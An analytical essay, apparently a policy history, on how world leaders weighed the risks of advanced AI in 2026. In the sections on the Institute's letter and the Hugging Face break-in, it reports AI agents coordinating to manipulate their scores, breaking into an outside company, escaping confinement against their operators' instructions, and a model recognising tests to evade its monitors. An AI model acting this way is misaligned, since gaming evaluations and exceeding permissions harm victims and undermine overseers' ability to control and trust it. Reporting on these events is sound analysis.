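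On 17 April Wiles and Bessent met Amodei at the White House. In Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, a Trump adviser said Wiles was supposed to hear Amodei out, work out which of his claims were nonsense and start to plan a way forward. She was vetting a source that many of her colleagues distrusted. Another official complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and added that it was succeeding.

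There is fairly good evidence that Wiles and Bessent both became worried. In May an official told Politico that Wiles was trying to stay in the middle but was "very much concerned" and rather hawkish. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately expressed alarm about how slowly the government was moving. He thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lacked urgency, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering. These accounts come from anonymous colleagues, but they were given within weeks of the events, and in October Wiles and Bessent were still pressing behind the scenes for some oversight.

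They worried about hacking, though, and none of these accounts describes either of them fearing that an AI system would escape human control. Bessent, whose job gave him reason to think first of the banks, had the same fear that Henry Paulson described to George W. Bush in 2007.

The government could also test this danger itself, so even officials who distrusted everything Amodei said could see what Mythos found. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

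Vance reportedly called the heads of AI companies in April and sounded alarmed, but he did not come to favour regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in late September he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The order that Trump postponed

By early May the White House was considering a formal role in testing new models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. Wiles responded on 6 May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Officials eventually agreed on a draft order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national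 security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he postponed it when executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the delay to a telephone call that day from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. On the call, he told Trump that voluntary testing would amount to licensing and slow companies down, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced AI, made similar calls.

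Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to hinder America's lead over China. We know the date of the call, what Sacks argued and what Trump did within hours, so the episode is better documented than most of Trump's encounters with evidence about AI. But the evidence Sacks offered was about the order, and in the reported conversation neither man said that Mythos was harmless.

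Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement. It allows the government up to 30 days with a new model before the company releases it to other trusted partners. The earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify, and it rules out using this part of the order to create compulsory licensing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year, according to Eastern Mirror.

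The order is some evidence that Trump accepted that AI could help hackers. It refers to "new national security considerations", and most of its instructions are about protecting government computers, finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems. It contains nothing about AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. Signing it required little sacrifice, since the companies could decline to take part and had already told officials they would cooperate.

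### Export controls on Anthropic

Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a much harsher measure, export controls on Anthropic. The company then took down Mythos and Fable, a model of the same class that it had just released to the public. The controls barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built the technology, from using it. About two weeks later, the government lifted the ban without a public explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the controls the most heavy-handed ever imposed on the AI industry and links them to officials' fear of Mythos.

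The decision looks like costly conduct because it took two of the best American models off the market, but most of the cost fell on Anthropic, which much of the administration already wanted to punish. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, pointed out that the government was loosening export controls on China at the time, and that the first target of its AI controls was an American company. Safety concerns did play some part, since Amazon had told Bessent about problems with Anthropic's models. It is hard to say how much of the decision came from fear of the models and how much from hostility to Anthropic.

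Lutnick's case shows that an official's policies can be a poor guide to his beliefs. He signed the year's most restrictive controls, yet according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), The Atlantic reported in September that he wanted Washington to stay out of the industry's way. The controls also restored his standing in the White House, where officials had criticised his television interviews and his grasp of his department.

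The reviews then broadened. In early August officials told companies that the government would check new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The policy exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify, although an executive at one company thought they could be just as dangerous. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House had finished the review framework by September but had not published it. By early October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

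Of Trump's orders, a June memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies came closest to addressing the problem of control. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it requires these agencies' AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable". It also tells the agencies to adopt AI faster. The requirement for control is weak evidence that Trump had considered the risk of human extinction, because military commanders want weapons that obey orders whether or not they worry about that risk.

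### "A SICK conspiracy"

In September the public debate shifted from hacking to extinction. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 September Amodei proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development and gain time to manage its risks. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it immediately.

Trump rejected the warnings over the next ten days. On the Sunday he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). On the Monday he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia and to his impeachments. He also described "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (posts quoted in The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). A week later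 he dismissed the idea that robots would attack people and likened people who warned of this to earlier prophets of doom. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than restrict it (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already had great power over the companies, and that his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things. In these posts, the danger comes from the people who run AI companies, and a strong president can stop them. Someone who believes this could approve the June export controls and still think an AI takeover is a fantasy.

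His officials were meanwhile treating the subject as urgent. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that some were also privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". But none of this is evidence that Trump privately agreed with them.

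### A new name for AI

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, where the administration also announced a voluntary accord with the industry. The same day he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

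Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Coxon and others fear that companies will build such a system, so a president who used the word in that sense would be conceding part of their argument. Trump, however, seems to mean it as a compliment. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, liked the new name because he thought "artificial" was not very flattering. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY" (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). The Steady State and Cash (2026) argue in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* that he is presenting himself as the technology's indispensable guardian. They are critics of Trump, but their reading fits his post about a "High IQ" president.

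He also set up a task force to recommend a policy within 120 days. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, argued that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. He and other officials wanted to rely mainly on outside audits and on reports to companies' own boards. Kupor thought these could be effective because a company that misled its board or investors might break securities law. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that when asked about disagreements in the administration, Kupor said everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win".

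### Why policy and rhetoric diverged

Trump may think the extinction warnings are wrong, which would be consistent with tighter policy. Suppose a president puts the chance of a ruinous AI-assisted cyberattack at 5 percent and the chance of a disastrous loss of control at 1 percent. Mythos is strong evidence for the first danger. If it is ten times as likely to appear when that danger is real as when it is not, her estimate should rise to about 34 percent. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because a model can be an excellent hacker and still follow instructions. If it is only 1.5 times as likely to appear when the second danger is real, that estimate should rise to about 1.5 percent. She could then reasonably order tests for hacking and tell reporters that she does not expect AI to destroy humanity.

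But "hoax" is a much stronger claim than "unlikely", because it implies that the people giving the warning do not believe it. That summer had also produced evidence about whether people can control AI, when AI agents escaped their confines and broke into outside companies' systems against their operators' instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Trump expressed no concern about these incidents. A leader weighing the evidence might have concluded that they were minor, but would probably have asked about them, as Trump may have done in private.

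Distrust of the people giving the warnings explains the word "hoax" better. *New AI battle* (Axios, 2025) reports that Amodei had publicly supported Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, in 2024 and stayed away from White House technology events. Sacks and his allies accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Vance publicly questioned why AI companies suddenly wanted the government to restrain them. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic was raising and spending billions on the technology it called dangerous. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company with Meta, which donated towards Trump's White House ballroom and hired one of his former advisers.

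Yet Wiles and Bessent, who worked for Trump, took Amodei seriously even though he was distrusted. They could check what he told them about hacking, but nobody could show Trump a future AI system escaping control, so Trump would have had to take Amodei's warning about that on trust.

Executives clearly influenced what Trump did. The calls in May are one example. Another is his July 2025 meeting with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, after which Trump allowed the company to sell China AI chips that his own government had blocked as a security threat. But his response to Musk suggests a limit to this influence. In May, Musk objected to an order on testing, and Trump postponed it the same day. In September, Musk endorsed a plan to slow AI down, and within two days Trump was calling the fears behind it a hoax. Trump seems to find executives persuasive when they ask for fewer restrictions,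 as we would expect from motivated reasoning. But these are only a handful of cases, and other executives may have told him in September that Musk was wrong.

Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most often. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he wrote in September. American experts put the country's lead at about six months, so a 90-day review could look like giving away half of it, although companies would have kept developing models during the review. But Trump's conduct only partly fits this explanation. Selling Nvidia's chips to China probably helped it catch up, and blocking Anthropic's models did nothing to slow China down. Sacks defended the chip sales by arguing that the world should depend on American technology. Racing was also not the only way to deal with China, since some Chinese officials were privately discussing a form of arms control for AI and the two governments planned talks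 on its risks.

Seeking votes does not explain the dismissals well. In a poll published in May, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, but more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, also signed a letter asking for tests. Trump called the danger a hoax seven weeks before the midterm elections, when promising safeguards would have been popular, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said. He may also have been responding to local campaigns against data centres, which had become an election issue and which he included in the same "conspiracy".

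Staff changes probably explain much of the policy. In Trump's first year back, he followed Sacks's advice to leave the industry alone. Sacks stepped down in late March, just before Mythos appeared, and Wiles and Bessent took up the subject. Policy could therefore have tightened without any change in Trump's beliefs. Sacks's call in May complicates this explanation, because it shows that an adviser without a full-time White House job could still overrule the people who worked there. But he won only a delay and a shorter review, and the officials got most of what they wanted.

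Wiles's departure is a partial test of this explanation. On 6 November Trump announced that she was moving to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Her successor, Stephen Miller, is best known for his work on immigration. At his first public appearance in the job, on 20 November, he praised Trump's record, starting with deregulation (Gooding, 2026, *Stephen Miller praises Trump in first public remarks as chief of staff*). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months. If the policy depended mainly on her, the reviews should weaken without her. If they survive, that could be because Trump wants them, but also because Bessent is still there or because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took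 charge of AI policy in October.

The White House may have begun to change what it said in public in November, when Fortune reported in a headline that it was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking people's bank accounts and airline tickets. Such an admission would concern the kind of danger that had worried Wiles and Bessent since April, and would not mean that Trump had changed his mind about extinction.

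## British and other leaders on the risks of advanced AI

On 30 November 2026, two months after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction. He had taken office that July with other priorities. An earlier prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had taken up the subject in 2023. Neither man's diaries, minutes or private letters are public, so the evidence of what they believed is mostly their public statements.

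### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published plans to regulate AI lightly, presenting the technology mainly as an economic opportunity. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) in Downing Street. His office said afterwards that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

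In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He adds that the pace "was surprising even to them". This is a retrospective account, and Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. Officials reviewing that appointment described him as "the driving force" behind the summit, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Their description confirms how hard he worked on the summit but doesn't establish what first worried him about AI.

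Sunak was already interested in AI before the meeting in May. A month earlier, his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, largely to help Britain build and use them. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce, and it turned towards safety. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Sunak also had help from Matt Clifford, another investor, who prepared the summit, and Henry de Zoete, his adviser on AI. All three arrived within a few months of the meeting, so we cannot tell whether the company heads or his own advisers persuaded Sunak.

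In a speech that October, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also announced a government institute to test advanced models, but said Britain would not rush to regulate. He probably became more worried in the spring of 2023, though the measures he proposed required little sacrifice.

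Keir Starmer, who replaced Sunak in July 2024, kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. He also made its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. Through her, the institute could reach the prime minister directly before Burnham took office.

### Burnham's first months

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and promised the biggest changes to Britain in forty years. He wanted to invest in the regions and move power out of London. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that week in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that he would have to balance these domestic aims against a harsher international contest over AI. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, but Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham said he'd had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI. The remark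 is useful evidence of his earlier view because it did not flatter him.

Ministers under Burnham's predecessor had already warned the public about AI and hacking. That April, two of them told business leaders in an open letter that AI models were learning to find weaknesses in software, which had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The technology secretary also hoped to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

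On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Burnham replied that AI posed "risks to our national security" but could also help to keep people safer. He said that Narayan's promotion had raised the level of discussion about AI in government. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that on the same day an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty.

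By September Burnham had publicly accepted that AI was dangerous, but he had not said that people might lose control of it. Davey's question was about access to a model, which gave Burnham no particular reason to mention extinction, so his silence is only weak evidence that he was unconcerned.

### The attack on the benefits system

On Thursday 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pensions and most of its benefits, shut down its online services after a cyberattack, though payments continued. The following Monday, Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer he said that the government was "confirming" this.

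*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out how little the government disclosed. Burnham did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone. Ministers named no suspect and did not say which agency had concluded that AI was involved. Downing Street was more cautious than Burnham, saying only that the evidence "suggested" AI tools.

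What Burnham should have learned from the attack depends on whether criminals directed the AI. If they did, the attack was only weak evidence that AI will escape human control, as was Mythos's skill at hacking. It would have been much stronger evidence if an AI agent had attacked the department against its operators' wishes. The attack's speed alone cannot settle the question, because skilled hackers also automate much of their work.

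Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That makes AI's involvement more plausible, though some of the increase may reflect investigators looking harder for it. The Centre had stressed that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness and that basic precautions still worked.

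### The Institute's letter

Burnham read to the committee from a four-page letter to him, dated 29 November, which his office published the next day at his request. The letter was from Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director and a former adviser to Sunak, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In their main conclusion, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, they said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

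The fear is of a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if people no longer have to take part. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that such a loop could leave too little time to measure what new models can do and to develop protections. It also acknowledges reasons progress could slow down.

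ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, gives the figures behind the first part of the argument. OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, he or she directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents completed nearly half of the research tasks lasting several hours without human help. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, used internal data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

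Other figures concern whether people can oversee all this work. About 30,000 AI agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people read around 50 of these, or one in 2,000. If 100 of the flagged records showed serious misbehaviour and reviewers chose records at random, they would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one of the 100. Reviewers presumably read the most suspicious records first, so their real chance should be higher, but it depends on how well the monitor ranks the records.

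AI systems have weaknesses as monitors too. When testers used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19 percent of known violations. It missed 51 percent when they also showed it the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. In the Institute's own tests, Astra recognised that it was being tested 85 percent of the time, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may behave well in tests but not in ordinary use.

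The letter also described one of the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

These figures support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research better than they support a forecast of lost control. But Anthropic and OpenAI supplied some of the most striking figures and decided for themselves what counts as research that AI "leads". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to make its models look capable. The evidence from tests and from the July attack is less open to this objection. It shows that present methods of control are unreliable, but it doesn't show that companies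 will fail to improve them in time.

De Zoete and Burnikell anticipated the demand for better proof, writing that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, just as a government should not wait for an epidemic before stockpiling vaccines. But it also means a lack of evidence would not count strongly against their warning, so a leader has to rely more than usual on the judgement of the people giving it.

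### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
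3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. A larger obstacle than timing is that the G20 works by consensus, and the president of the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, rejects international guardrails. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American counterpart of Britain's Institute has about one-eighth of the British body's budget.

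At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury must have planned that spending before the attack, and officials had been working on the promised national cyber plan for months, so neither is good evidence that Burnham changed his mind in November.

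Burnham did not promise a law to control the companies, although his Labour Party had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. Khan notes that the government had refused to commit itself to an AI bill or regulator only weeks earlier. A bill would have risked a quarrel with Trump and with companies whose investment Britain wants. So far, Burnham has had to give up very little to adopt his new language, which may reflect the limits on what he can do more than what he believes.

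### What may have changed Burnham's mind

Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is the closest he came to describing a change of mind, but he was talking about how much attention AI receives, not his own estimate of the danger. He also said the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

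The timing of his statement is a poor guide to when he became worried, because the Liaison Committee questions prime ministers only a few times a year, on dates arranged in advance. He may have reached his view weeks earlier and used the hearing to announce it.

The cyberattack made AI politically urgent for him because it hit a service that millions of people use and he had to explain what had happened. It could explain his September remarks about national security, but not why he began to talk about AI building itself, which is a different danger. Still, a shock like this may make a leader more willing to listen to warnings about other dangers.

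The Institute's warnings explain that part better, since Burnham repeated their central claim almost word for word, including the admission that the authors were highly uncertain. But the letter was almost certainly not the first he had heard of it. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, he had telephoned Amodei and Hassabis to ask what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace. His office also referred to conversations with the Institute "over recent days". De Zoete and Burnikell were probably writing down what he had already heard, in a form the public could read.

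The company heads could vouch for the Institute, much as Henry Paulson vouched for Mike McConnell's warning to George W. Bush. But Burnham should not have treated their answers as fully independent, because the Institute's letter relied partly on figures from their companies. The Institute's own tests gave him evidence that did not depend on the companies' word. Trump seems to have had no comparable source he trusted on loss of control.

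Narayan had been in Cabinet since July, so his presence cannot explain why Burnham's language changed in November. He may have made the change possible by continuing to raise the subject with his colleagues and helping the Institute get access to government. His public advice since then has been mostly about hacking. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack.

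Burnham probably made so much of the issue partly because he wanted to lead abroad. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and he had chosen to hold its summit in Manchester, where he used to be mayor. Britain also already had respected experts on AI safety. But he could have sought attention by promoting investment instead of warning about loss of control. When France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he emphasised investment and announced €109 billion of it.

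The Institute is therefore the most likely source of what Burnham now says about control, while the attack and the G20 presidency gave him reasons to say it loudly. This judgement is tentative because it was made within days of the statement and without any private records. Such records may emerge later, as Boris Johnson's climate slides did only because journalists asked for them. The most useful would be notes of the Saturday calls and anything the Institute told Burnham between July and October. If he heard the same warning in September and did nothing, an event that autumn, perhaps the attack, probably moved him to act. If he first heard it in November, the briefing may have been enough.

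### King Charles, Xi Jinping and other heads of state

King Charles, who is Britain's head of state but has no executive power, had spoken in stronger terms before Burnham did. On 17 September 2026 he hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, among them Hassabis and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him warning of the "existential dangers" of AI "falling into the wrong hands" and asking whether people need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". "Falling into the wrong hands" refers to misuse, so headlines that quoted only "existential dangers" made his remark sound more like a warning about AI acting on its own.

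The king's speech probably expressed a settled view, since he had published an article about the possible dangers of nanotechnology in 2004 and sent a recorded message to the 2023 Bletchley summit urging governments to tackle AI's risks together. His actions can't show how worried he is, because he has no power to pass laws or spend public money on AI. He can bring people together, though, and Narayan heard him speak. There is no evidence yet linking that meeting to what Burnham said ten weeks later.

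Later that month a group of heads of state published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the Finnish president's website. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks alone. His response, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), also mentions leaders' calls for a new international institution. A joint text is weak evidence of what any one signatory believes, since officials negotiate the wording and leaders may sign to please their allies.

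China's president, Xi Jinping, has publicly expressed both ambition and caution about AI for years. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that China should lead the world in AI and make sure the technology was safe, reliable and controllable. In April 2025 he told the same body that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The later remarks are somewhat more specific about danger, but this looks like only a change of emphasis.

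Xi's remarks followed lectures to the Politburo by two Chinese computer scientists, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. These are dated encounters with named experts, which are rare in Chinese politics. But Xi's staff would normally have prepared his remarks beforehand, so the remarks do not show that either lecture affected him. The public accounts also come from state media, which do not report doubts or disagreements.

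It is also unclear what Xi means by "controllable". He could mean that people must be able to stop an AI system that misbehaves, or that the Party must control what AI tells the public. China's 2023 rules require the output of AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so he probably means the second at least some of the time.

Xi Jinping's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. The agreement shows he was willing to acknowledge with a rival one catastrophic use of AI. But it required neither country to give up a weapon or accept inspections, and any leader who wants to keep command of his own arsenal would have reason to agree to it.

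## How far the earlier cases carry over to AI

When Xi and Biden met in Lima, both already knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. A leader who hears that people may lose control of AI has much less evidence to judge by. Most of the other relevant differences between AI and the earlier technologies also make it harder for a leader to come to believe in the danger, but a few may make it easier.

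### A danger without a Hiroshima

Eisenhower and Kennedy needed officials to tell them how many people a nuclear war would kill, but they already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that a bomb could destroy a city. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* calls this kind of evidence a "visceral example of danger" and warns that future technologies may not provide one before governments try to control them. Loss of control of an AI system has not yet caused a catastrophe, so leaders have to rely on forecasts when they decide how to act.

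The earlier case closest to AI is McConnell's warning to Bush about a kind of attack on the banks that had never happened. McConnell made it vivid by comparing it to 11 September. People who warn about AI compare it to pandemics and nuclear war, but such comparisons convey how bad a disaster would be, not how likely it is.

This difference makes it harder for leaders to change their beliefs about AI risk, although the difference is shrinking. Participants in a Hoover Institution discussion lamented that today's political leaders have no personal memory of nuclear danger.

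The nearest thing to a warning event for AI is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He also asked about other cases of AI models "going rogue", so he was treating the break-in as more than one company's mistake. But nobody died, and a leader could also find that reassuring, just as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were reassured when earlier rovers survived the storm.

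### Experts who disagree

Physicists in the 1950s agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to London. They had no special knowledge of how likely a war was, and presidents did not expect them to have any. AI researchers disagree about both how likely a disaster is and what it would look like. When Geoffrey Hinton and other AI pioneers began issuing warnings, O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that not everyone thought the situation was so dire.

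When experts disagree, a leader can easily believe the one she prefers. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent, then hears a warning from one scientist and a reassurance from another who is equally good. Each scientist is five times as likely to make his statement if it is true as if it is false. The two statements cancel out, so her estimate should stay at 2 percent. But if she dislikes the warning and treats that ratio as only 1.5, while accepting the reassurance in full, her estimate will fall to about 0.6 percent.

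Of the earlier cases, the debate over fallout from nuclear tests is the closest to AI. Jervis noticed that people's views on the science in that debate tended to match the policy they already wanted.

### Warnings from the people who sell AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that large groups of AI agents could be able to take control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not work harder on safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). His company was selling AI agents at the time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes British legislators who suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment, which she calls a fair concern.

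McConnell is again the closest case, because he had worked for a contractor that sold cyberdefence. But that contractor sold protection from the danger, whereas AI companies are building the product they warn about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares their warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few companies would advertise that way, so the warnings are hard to dismiss as ordinary salesmanship, though they may appeal to investors who want to own a technology powerful enough to be dangerous.

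This difference probably makes leaders harder to convince unless someone without a stake confirms the warning, as Paulson did for Bush. García Martínez answers the objection by pointing to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees willing to give up shares worth millions. These people had less to gain from exaggerating, though some of them learned to think about AI in the same small community as the company heads.

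### Immediate benefits and rapid change

Nixon had little use for the biological weapons he gave up, whereas AI is already useful to businesses, hospitals and armies, and governments hope it will make their countries richer. The closest earlier case is Gorbachev, who distrusted some of his country's reactors but resisted closing them because the country needed their electricity. If leaders reason from what they want to be true, AI's large benefits should make them slower to accept that it is dangerous.

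Leaders also hear far more from people who promote AI's benefits. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but those who meet mostly with industry will know much more about AI's commercial potential than about how it might fail.

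Yet people who see no benefits in AI may not see the danger either. One parliamentary aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that the recipes weren't very good. Someone who thinks that is unlikely to believe AI could escape human control, so an impressive, useful system might make the warning more credible.

The speed of AI progress could make leaders more or less likely to believe in its risks. A leader can see how this year's systems differ from last year's, and short-term forecasts such as Amodei's soon turn out right or wrong. But if they turn out wrong, leaders may distrust the next warning. A leader may also keep judging AI by a system she tried two years ago. Churchill faced a similar problem in 1954, when he had to grasp that the hydrogen bomb was far more destructive than the atomic bomb. He did so within weeks of reading a speech, but a leader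 may have to revise her view of AI every few months.

### What campaigners learned from briefing legislators

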